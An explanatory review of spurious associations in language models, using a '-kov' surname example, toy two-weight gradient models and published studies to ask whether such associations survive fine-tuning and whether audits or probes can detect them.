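# Spurious associations in language models: whether they survive fine-tuning and whether behavioural audits can find them

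## What a spurious association is and how a model comes to hold one

A spurious association is a link between a cue and an outcome that held in a model's training data but gives no good reason to expect the outcome in the case at hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn such links because they are trained to predict text, and a link can improve prediction without reflecting how the world works. For example, a model trained on many articles about Russians whose surnames end in "-kov" may generate the claim that Ivan Petkov, a dentist from Plovdiv in Bulgaria, was born in Russia. The further training that developers do before release may not remove this link, and auditors who question the model afterwards may not find it.

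The term comes from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The two vary together, although lighting the beach with a floodlight would not change the tide. A forecaster could still predict the tides fairly well from the light, so a non-causal correlation can be useful, and machine-learning researchers mostly object to correlations on other grounds. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang sorted, some under several headings, 126 criticised correlations that fail on new data, 104 correlations irrelevant to the task, 80 harmful ones and 53 ones that a human would not use. Only 12 relied on a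 causal definition. A definition that depends on the case at hand is closest to the criticism about new data.

One survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the correct label. This definition fits surnames badly, since they predict birthplace rather well. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) draws a better distinction, between two properties. A cue is informative if knowing it changes the odds of the outcome, and an outcome is invariant to a cue if changing the cue would not change the outcome. Suppose restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable review, but "the pizza was delicious" is still favourable if "sushi" replaces "pizza". In the classic spurious correlation, the cue is informative and the outcome is invariant to it. Word counts can show only whether a cue is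 informative. Invariance depends on what causes what, and Eisenstein's main conclusion is that somebody has to supply that knowledge from outside the data.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a cue relates to an outcome. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would change if the cue did. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the outcome where both were missing, and a cue's spuriousness is one minus the probability of sufficiency. For birthplace, a surname scores zero on both probabilities, because changing a person's name does not change where they were born. The word "not" is a harder case, because it cannot by itself determine whether one sentence contradicts another, but a good model has to use it, since ignoring it would often lead to the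 wrong answer. Surnames are easier to study, because a known birthplace should stay the same whatever surname appears with it.

### Why prediction rewards the cue

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program feeds the model a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Any cue that makes the next token easier to guess lowers the loss, whether or not it reflects a cause, and training strengthens the model's use of it. Researchers call the resulting model a base model.

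The "-kov" surname example comes from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which also reports a controlled experiment on surnames. The counts below are invented and describe a corpus that gives the correct birthplace of each of 100,000 people.

| Surname | Born in Russia | Born elsewhere | Total | Share born in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "-kov" | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
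| Any other ending | 9,100 | 89,900 | 99,000 | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 10% |

If the only options are "Russia" and "elsewhere", a model that ignores surnames can do no better than give "Russia" a probability of 10% for everybody. Its average loss on the 1,000 people with "-kov" names is then 0.9 × 2.30 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 2.08 in natural logarithms. A model that uses the surname and gives "Russia" a probability of 90% has an average loss of about 0.33 on the same people. Any other probability, including 100%, gives a higher loss, so training pushes the model towards the share in the data.

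The loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30 for each of the 100 people born elsewhere, but it falls by the same amount for each of the 900. The training program makes this change because it adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

The 90% figure describes the corpus exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the pretraining loss naturally produces this match between probabilities and frequencies, which statisticians call calibration. The errors come when the model has to give one answer. If it has no other information about the 1,000 people and always gives its most likely answer, it answers "Russia" for all of them and is wrong about 100.

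A model may have learned a particular person's birthplace from the text, so the surname matters most when that memory is weak. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain why using Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an output given an input is proportional to the probability of the input given the output, multiplied by how common the output is. When the input leaves the model uncertain, the model favours common outputs. They found this effect even in tasks with a single right answer. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

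Real models use names in this way. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT, an early Google language model, for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It answered "French" for Jean Marais and "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, who was French but had an Italian-sounding name. The name alone could have produced either answer, so even the correct one is suspect. To measure how much such hints helped, the researchers removed questions containing them from a test of factual knowledge. BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% without questions whose answer appears in the name itself (such as the maker of the Fiat Multipla), and to 20.2% without questions about people whose names hint at the answer.

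Newer models have learned far more of these links. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini only a person's name and a list of 99 nationalities. The model picked the right one about 76% of the time, compared with 48% for the best classifier trained for the task. The model saw full names, so some of its success may come from recalling particular people. Inoshita also lists reasons why names can mislead: "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and migration and international marriage mean that a person's name may not match their nationality.

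### Errors that look similar

Every statement in the table's corpus is true, but the model still gets 100 people wrong. These errors differ from a false fact copied from the data, as when a careless biography wrongly gives Petkov's birthplace as Moscow and the model repeats it. An editor could find and correct that sentence. Kalai and colleagues classify such copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out".

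A poorly grounded belief comes instead from too little evidence. Kalai and colleagues analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and show that a base model's error rate on them should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. These errors tend to vary between attempts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The surname link rests on plenty of evidence, a thousand people in the example, but that evidence is about other people. It pulls the model towards the same wrong answer each time, so a check for inconsistent answers is likely to miss the error.

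A spurious association is hardest to distinguish from a true correlation wrongly applied to an individual. Suppose that people with "-kov" surnames are born in Russia more often than people in general. Someone who knew only a stranger's surname would be right to say "probably Russia", but wrong to state it as fact. With a spurious association, the rate itself is no guide to the case. At a clinic in Sofia, where "-kov" is an ordinary Bulgarian ending, 90% is the wrong figure. And if the user has supplied a document that gives the birthplace, the surname provides no further information about it.

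The same learned link can produce both errors, depending on how the model uses it. Wang and colleagues call both a "spurious correlation", which is reasonable for a study of confident mistakes. Because the term covers both, a wrong answer consistent with a surname does not by itself prove that the underlying rate was wrong.

### What happens after pretraining

A base model continues text, and developers train it further to turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning is any later training of the pretrained weights, and post-training is the whole sequence of fine-tuning stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. The loss is usually the same next-token loss as in pretraining, computed on a much smaller and more selective set of texts.

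Preference optimisation trains a language model using judgements about which responses are better. One common version trains a second model to predict those judgements, then rewards the language model for responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), requires only a label of good or bad on each response.

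Low-rank adapters (LoRA) let a developer do any of this while training far fewer weights. The developer freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter can still change what the model does with the frozen weights.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic nature more than instruction tuning does, because it goes on for much longer. That is a reason to suspect that pretrained associations last, but McCoy and colleagues did not test this.

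### Inherited or newly taught

A model can also learn spurious associations from fine-tuning data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added false cues to the training data. In one setting, the answers marked correct contained a date unrelated to the question, so a model could learn that answers with dates are good answers. They trained Llama models with instruction-style fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples carried the false cue. Accuracy was lower with more contamination on some tasks, but on others it changed little or even rose. These results concern associations introduced during fine-tuning, so they don't show what happens to one the model already had, such as the "-kov" surname association. The following sections cover that case.

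In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) draw the same distinction in a causal diagram. They represent inherited bias as a hidden common cause that associates the events in a question with particular answers before fine-tuning starts. Fine-tuning on a small or narrow dataset can then add new associations. They replace the events with placeholders, which breaks the old associations, and assign the placeholders random letters, which prevents new ones.

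In a finished model the two sources are hard to tell apart, since a fine-tuning set with its own surplus of Russian Petkovs would strengthen the inherited link. To separate them, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, train each of two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets and check whether a pattern of bias follows the pretrained model or the dataset. Researchers still dispute how much social bias, in particular, passes from pretraining to the fine-tuned model.

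### Survival, influence and detection

There are three questions about an inherited association: whether it survives fine-tuning, whether it then affects what the model does, and whether anyone can detect it, given that nobody wrote it down and no single training sentence contains it. The first two can have different answers. A model might retain the "-kov" link but never act on it, because it has learned to look up birthplaces or to answer "I don't know".

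Attempts to detect spurious associations fall into two broad groups. The first is behavioural audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. One type, the contradiction audit, flags the model only when its answers disagree with each other, for example when it gives Petkov's birthplace as Moscow in one reply and Plovdiv in the next. The second group requires access to the model's internals. For example, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) to predict something such as whether the coming answer is wrong.

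Researchers often grade both sorts of detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector scores two errors at 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers at 0.5 and 0.2. The error has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Because AUROC pools all the errors in a test, a detector that easily catches wandering birthdays can have a high AUROC while missing most of the misplaced Petkovs, if the test contains few misplaced Petkovs.

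## Why fine-tuning can leave an association in place

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, changes a weight only if the training examples produce a gradient on it. If a fine-tuning set contains no surnames, no example in it produces a gradient on the link between "-kov" and Russia, so the link can survive training unchanged. A model with only two weights can show both this and what does remove the link.

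### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has to decide whether a person was born in Russia. The input x is +1 for a surname ending in "-kov", −1 for a surname that the pretraining corpus links to other countries, and 0 if the prompt has no surname. The input z is +1 if the prompt includes a biography with a Russian birthplace, −1 if the biography gives another birthplace, and 0 if there is no biography. The correct answer y is +1 for Russia and −1 for elsewhere. The model's output is

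f = s·x + d·z

where s is the weight on the surname and d the weight on the document. Pretraining has left s = 1 and d = 0, so the model answers from the surname and ignores the biography. In the fine-tuning set every prompt has a biography, and the biography is always right.

Take the squared loss ½(f − y)² and a learning rate η of 0.1. Each step then makes two updates, with averages over the whole fine-tuning set:

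s ← s − η × average of (f − y)·x

d ← d − η × average of (f − y)·z

If no prompt contains a surname, x is 0 in every example and the first average is exactly 0, so the surname weight stays at 1 however long training lasts. The weight d climbs towards 1 (it reaches 0.995 after 50 steps) and the loss falls almost to zero, so the developer sees a successful run. The model still outputs 1, for Russia, when it is given a "-kov" surname and no biography.

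Now suppose every prompt has a surname, and the surname points to the wrong answer in a share c of them. These are counterexamples, such as a Petkov from Plovdiv. The average of x·z is 1 − 2c, and the average in the update for s works out as s + (d − 1)(1 − 2c). At the start this equals 2c, and the one for d equals −2c, so s falls by exactly as much as d rises. Their sum stays at 1, and after t steps

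s = (1 − 2ηc)^t

When c = 0, the surname already predicts every answer, so the loss is zero from the start, s never changes, and the model never learns to use the biography. The last column below gives the output for a "-kov" person whose biography names Bulgaria, where the right answer is −1.

| Fine-tuning data | s after 50 steps | s after 200 steps | Output after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surnames | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
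| Surnames, no counterexamples | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1% counterexamples | 0.90 | 0.67 | +0.34 |
| 10% counterexamples | 0.36 | 0.02 | −0.96 |
| 50% counterexamples | 0.01 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Two details make the association harder to remove in real models. First, language models train on a logarithmic loss, which never reaches zero, so a cue that still predicts the answer keeps gaining weight. With the logistic version of that loss and no counterexamples, s rises from 1 to about 1.7 in 50 steps. Second, if the biographies are noisy, the surname still helps predict the answer even when it is sometimes wrong. With 10% counterexamples and noise of variance 0.25 on z, s settles at about 0.33 instead of 0.

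Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but at ordinary settings it barely changes idle weights, which receive no gradient. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on 393,000 examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01. Over the roughly 246,000 steps this takes, an idle weight falls from 1 to 0.95 if each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.00002 × 0.01, as the common AdamW optimiser does at a constant learning rate. A more typical three epochs would leave it at 0.99. If the decay is instead added to the gradient before the Adam optimiser rescales it, it could shrink an idle weight to almost nothing over the 20-epoch run. With LoRA, decay shrinks the adapter and not the frozen weights, so it pulls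 the model back towards its pretrained state.

*Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves the no-surname case for linear models in general. Its running example is an image classifier that recognises lighters by their flames. If no fine-tuning image contains a flame, every update is at right angles to the flame direction, so the weight along that direction never changes. The paper also proves that blending pictures of lit lighters into the images of every class drives that weight to zero, because the flame then no longer helps predict the class.

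Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, restate the result and infer that if the fine-tuning data contain a different spurious cue from the inherited one, the fine-tuned model relies on both. They fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products and tested it on 20 kinds of shifted data, such as later time periods. The fine-tuned model did worse than both the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch. Reliance on both cues would explain this, but fine-tuning can also damage a model in other ways. If the fine-tuning data contain the inherited cue itself, the inference does not apply and the outcome depends on c.

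### What changes when weights are shared

The proof needs the surname to have a weight of its own. In a neural network, the surname's signal passes through weights that carry other signals as well, and fine-tuning can change those without a single surname in the data. The smallest example multiplies everything by one shared weight v:

f = v(s·x + d·z)

The surname's effective weight is now v·s. If v = 1, s = 1 and d = 0 at the start, fine-tuning on biographies without surnames still leaves s unchanged, but it raises v and d until their product is 1. With small steps, v ends at about 1.27, so the surname's influence grows by 27%.

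Sharing a weight can also weaken the link for an ending that is absent from the fine-tuning set. Suppose a second ending, "-in", is coded in the same way as "-kov", has the same starting weight, and also passes through v, while the biography has a separate path. The fine-tuning set contains no "-kov" names, but it pairs "-in" with the right and the wrong answer equally often. Training shrinks both v and the "-in" weight. Because "-kov" also passes through v, its effective weight falls from 1 to about 0.16 after 200 steps.

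Experiments on image networks have found that an association can survive fine-tuning or fade. Xue and colleagues trained a network to separate tigers and tulips from leopards and tractors, then fine-tuned it on tigers and leopards only. After 400 epochs of fine-tuning, it still put about 80% of tulips in the right group. When the researchers pasted half-images of tulips into images from both classes, accuracy on tulips eventually fell to chance.

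They also tested a network that recognised 76.9% of lighters with a flame and 13.9% of those without. Fine-tuning on images selected to exclude flames changed these figures to 43.6% and 26.4%, cutting the gap from 63 points to 17. The same network used collars to recognise Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, with a gap of about 43 points both before and after fine-tuning. The linear model therefore predicts the result for collars but not for flames, and the experiment doesn't explain the difference.

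### Counterexamples in the fine-tuning data

Tu and colleagues provided the clearest early evidence on counterexamples in language models. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a standard training set, the second sentence usually follows from the first if all its words appear in the first. A separate test called HANS includes pairs that break this rule. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists." BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, about the same as guessing. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the larger RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

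Pretraining helped the models learn from a few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, but without them it gave little protection against relying on word overlap. MNLI contains 727 of these counterexamples, about 0.2% of the data. The researchers deleted examples in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that had the most overlap. By the time they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of examples at random did no harm.

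Learning from so few counterexamples takes longer training. Accuracy on ordinary test items levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, so a developer who stopped training once ordinary accuracy levelled off would stop too early. The two-weight model also learns slowly from rare counterexamples. When they make up 0.2% of the data, it needs about 1,700 steps to halve the surname weight, compared with seven when they make up half.

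A few counterexamples aren't always enough, either. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the training data included 247 pairs with identical words but different meanings. No pretrained model scored above 43% on a test made of such pairs. In many of them, a subtle change in word order changes the meaning, and even models trained directly on nearly 12,000 of these pairs reached only about 90%.

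The word-overlap shortcut comes from the fine-tuning data, so these results concern how a model avoids learning a shortcut and may not apply to a model that already has one. Xue and colleagues came closer to testing that case. They trained BERT to detect toxic comments after removing every non-toxic comment that mentioned Black people. The classifier recognised 97% of the toxic comments that mentioned Black people, but only about 18% of the non-toxic ones. Further training on data that still lacked those non-toxic comments raised the second figure only to 21.8%. It rose to 62.8% when they mixed the internal representations of toxic comments that mentioned Black people into those of other comments, so that the cue appeared with both labels. Even then, the classifier misjudged more than a third of the non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people.

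### Wrappers over a surviving capability

Better answers after fine-tuning do not prove that the old computation is gone. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied the insides of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) whose abilities they knew exactly. They made some by compiling a program directly into the weights and trained others on strings from a formal grammar. The original task was to count the letter "a", and the new task was to count "b". In some fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could answer correctly by counting the "a"s and adding one.

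Jain and colleagues took grammar models that could count "a" but had almost no practice at counting "b", and fine-tuned them to count "b" at a low learning rate. The models then seemed to have lost the ability to count "a", but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored it and impaired the new ability. Simple linear probes could also read the number of "a"s from the models' activations. Jain and colleagues call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of a capability that is still there.

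The same researchers found something similar in models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, between 44% and 88% of the stories contained a twist, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove the ability. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached only 31%.

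If the surname link behaves like these capabilities, a model that has learned to answer "I don't know" might still compute "Russia" first, and a little more training could bring that answer back. This extrapolates from small models' ability to count letters and write plot twists. However, Jain and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate did change the original computation in a compiled model, provided the fine-tuning data contained no false cue that made the old ability useful.

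Some of what survives fine-tuning should be kept, such as the knowledge that "-kov" is a Slavic ending. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that removes correlations picked up during fine-tuning but keeps the underlying factors.

The share of weights that post-training changes depends heavily on the method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models before and after each training stage. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction tuning, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. These percentages don't measure how many associations survive. In the shared-weight example, s never changed, yet the surname's influence rose in one case and collapsed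 in the other. An update that changes most weights may also change each one so little that the old computation still works.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that fine-tuned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further. They call this elasticity and divide it into two parts. A pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour ("resistance"), and the further a model is moved from that behaviour, the faster it returns to it ("rebound").

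One theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since the better it predicts the data, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. The model is trained on a large dataset and a small one, then disturbed by training on an even smaller third one. Under the theory's assumptions, the model's fit to each of the first two datasets worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning set, a disturbance should damage what the model learned in fine-tuning on the order of 10,000 times faster than what it learned in pretraining.

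To test whether models resist fine-tuning, researchers saved successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap ranged from nearly 0.1 to 0.0002. The two directions used different target texts, so part of the gap may reflect how predictable those texts were.

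The test for rebound, meaning a return to pretrained behaviour, first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the positive or safe examples scored higher on positivity or safety before the second stage, and their scores fell faster during it. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. This is decent evidence that a small amount of opposing data can undo fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour, because the opposing data themselves push the model towards negative reviews or unsafe replies.

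A more basic problem is that the theory treats the model as if it were trained on all the datasets together, when in practice fine-tuning comes last. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends elasticity to individual training examples, describes the pretraining corpus as exerting a pull orders of magnitude stronger than the alignment data. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train on that corpus, so the corpus can affect the result only through the weights the model starts with. In the two-weight model, 50 steps on balanced data remove the surname link whether the model learned it from a thousand sentences or a billion. A larger corpus may build a link into more of a real network and so make it harder to remove, but that needs separate evidence. Ji and colleagues tested sentiment and safety, not whether a suppressed factual association comes back.

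### Replacing the cue

Causality-aware post-training, the method in which Gui and Ji replace the events in a question with random letters, keeps the cue away from the model. Their causal graph explains why this should work. A question X has two causes: the events it mentions, E, and its logical structure, S. Only the structure determines the answer, Y:

E → X ← S → Y

Events and structure may be independent in the world, but both shape the question, so each can carry information about the other once the question is fixed. Statisticians call this collider bias. A model trained on a skewed selection of questions can then learn to guess the answer from the events. For example, it can predict "yes" from the words "smoking" and "lung cancer" before it has worked through the premises. In the graph of the pretrained model, this link runs through the hidden common cause, U, and replacing "smoking"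 with a random letter removes the arrow from U to E.

The intended prediction is the sum over structures s of P(Y|s)·P(s|X). The paper wrongly attributes the spurious dependence to an additional factor, P(e|X,s), which sums to 1 over all events e and drops out. The bias must therefore enter through P(s|X), the model's estimate of the structure. Hiding the events could still improve that estimate, so the method does not depend on this error.

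They tested it on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no logic questions, with versions that agree with common sense and "anti-sense" versions in which swapped events make the scenario implausible. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 90% of the data, with answers only, scored 100% on the common-sense questions and 58% on the anti-sense ones. It had scored 61.5% on the anti-sense questions with 100 examples, so much more data of the same kind did not help. This matches the table row with surnames and no counterexamples. With the events replaced, the model scored 99.25% on the common-sense questions and 91.5% on the anti-sense ones. On CLadder, a harder test of causal reasoning, the model scored 90% and 87% after ordinary fine-tuning, and replacement made little difference.

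These results don't show that the method erased an inherited association, because another model, GPT-4o-mini, also replaces the events at test time, so the words that would trigger the association never reach the fine-tuned model. This works well for logic puzzles but would be less useful for questions about a named person, where the name is needed to find the right record. The 58% also doesn't show how much of the problem came from pretraining, since the common-sense questions could have taught the same shortcut during fine-tuning.

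### How far the argument goes

The zero-gradient argument shows that an association can survive by default, but not that every association will. General instruction data contain many names, so a common surname will usually receive some gradient, and its weight may then rise or fall. A rare ending or a phrase from a specialist field is more likely to be missing from the data. Even then, changes to shared weights may weaken the association, as happened with the flames.

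A surviving link may also have little effect. If further training raised d to 3 and left s at 1, the model would follow the biography whenever the two conflicted and rely on the surname only when there was no biography. Anyone could find the leftover link in the two-weight model by reading s. The nearest equivalent in a language model is to inspect its output-layer weights, which are much harder to interpret. One way to study how often inherited associations last in real models is the cross-tuning that Itzhak and colleagues used, in which different pretrained models go through the same fine-tuning.

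## Comparisons of existing models before and after adaptation

Researchers test whether inherited associations last in real models by measuring a bias in a pretrained model before and after adapting the model to a task through fine-tuning or prompting. Most study social biases, such as a link between the pronoun "she" and nursing, which can mislead in the same way as a surname.

These comparisons test the claim that stereotypes a model absorbs in pretraining carry over into its behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this the "bias transfer hypothesis" in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Published results conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers adapted the models and measured the bias.

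### The early dispute

The earliest papers in this dispute, from 2022 and 2023, are now dated. Their models were far smaller than today's assistants, and two of the three main papers studied image classifiers, which don't process text.

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using a dataset of more than 400,000 biographies. The second was to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For the second task, they checked how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

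Subtracting a bias-related component from RoBERTa's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, reduced its gender bias before it was fine-tuned on the biographies. Bias at that stage was measured by comparing the probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "She is a nurse". After fine-tuning, the correction made almost no difference. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. Even at 50 times the normal strength of the correction, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original pattern.

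A RoBERTa model fine-tuned from random weights, without pretraining, ended up with much the same bias. Its bias correlated with the pretrained model's at 0.93 across occupations and 0.64 across identity terms. The fine-tuning data alone could therefore produce most of the occupational bias. A regression supported this conclusion, as a 10% rise in the share of she/her biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's relative success on them. Reducing the pretrained bias by as much as the correction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

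These results suggest that developers should clean the fine-tuning data, but simple cleaning failed on the pretrained model. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left a pattern that correlated at 0.94 with the original. Steed and colleagues also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term. This removed the old pattern in the model without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09), but with pretraining the correlation was still 0.93, and the classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic.

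The deletion experiment in this study is good evidence for bias transfer, although later papers tend to cite the study as evidence against it. The two models were fine-tuned on the same data, so the surviving pattern must have come from pretraining. The gradient argument also predicts that such a pattern will survive when its cue is missing from the fine-tuning set.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that a bias in an image model could persist after fine-tuning on data designed to counteract it. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and pretrained a network on the result. After fine-tuning on other pictures, none with squares, the network still misclassified pictures with an added square that it classified correctly without one. They then added squares evenly across all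 classes in the fine-tuning data. This removed the effect when they trained every layer, but only part of it when they trained just the last layer.

They found that biases nobody had planted behaved similarly. ImageNet includes a class for tennis balls, and a network trained on it associates yellow circles with that class. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class, the network still reacted to a yellow circle pasted onto a picture. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

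Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also studied image models and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained one network to recognise gender and others to recognise features such as hats, then fine-tuned each to detect 11 facial attributes from 1,024 pictures. Starting from the gender network produced more gender bias than starting from the others for four attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. With more pictures the difference disappeared, at about 500 for earrings and 4,000 for eye bags.

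They also showed that a modest change in the fine-tuning data could greatly reduce bias. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in one fine-tuning set, the resulting classifier's false positive rate for eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points, while the classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC was 0.85. Some of the original gap probably came from the skewed fine-tuning set itself, so these figures are better evidence of how well developers can control the final bias than of how much of an inherited association they erased.

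Wang and Russakovsky trained every layer, and they suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze some. The experiment with the scattered squares supports this. Most of the other results also fall into place when sorted by what the fine-tuning data contained:

| Study | Cue in the fine-tuning data | Layers trained | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Present, with its own skew | All | Mostly follows the fine-tuning data |
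| Steed and colleagues | Deleted | All | Pretrained pattern stays |
| Steed and colleagues | Pronouns balanced within each job | All | Original pattern stays |
| Salman and colleagues (images) | Absent | Last or all | Persists, less so if all are trained |
| Salman and colleagues (images) | Spread evenly over classes | Last only | Persists in part |
| Salman and colleagues (images) | Spread evenly over classes | All | Gone |
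| Wang and Russakovsky (images) | Present, with the skew reduced | All | Shrinks with the skew |

The balanced biographies are harder to explain, because equal numbers of she/her and he/him nurses should have the same effect as evenly scattered squares. However, the classifier never saw the pronouns, only indirect clues such as the word "mother", and balancing the number of biographies doesn't change how those clues appear within them. A yellow square is a single cue that an experimenter can place at will, whereas gender in a biography is spread over hundreds of words. A dataset can therefore have equal numbers of she/her and he/him biographies and still contain few real counterexamples.

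### Invented nationalities in summaries

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested whether a person's name could override their stated nationality when a model summarises their biography. This is the closest study to the "-kov" example.

They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from fifteen countries and replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. In one paragraph, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, still described as being from France and a five-time French 100-metre champion. BART, a Facebook model fine-tuned to write short news summaries, wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph did not mention Tokyo or his parents.

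Ladhak and colleagues counted a summary as an error if it gave the nationality associated with the inserted name. To measure the association before fine-tuning, they had BART fill in the blank in "[Name] is a citizen of ___" and recorded how often it named the right country. They also compared fine-tuning all the weights, only small added modules called adapters, and only the last layer of the decoder.

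| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right country guessed from the name, before fine-tuning | 14.3% | 54.5% | 71.2% | 35.3% | |
| Errors after training all weights | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% | 12.9% |
| Errors after training adapters | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% | 6.7% |
| Errors after training the last layer | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

The more reliably BART could predict a country from a name, the more often its summaries invented that nationality. Across the fifteen countries, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.8. It was about the same for PEGASUS, a Google model that copies much longer stretches of the article and made far fewer errors.

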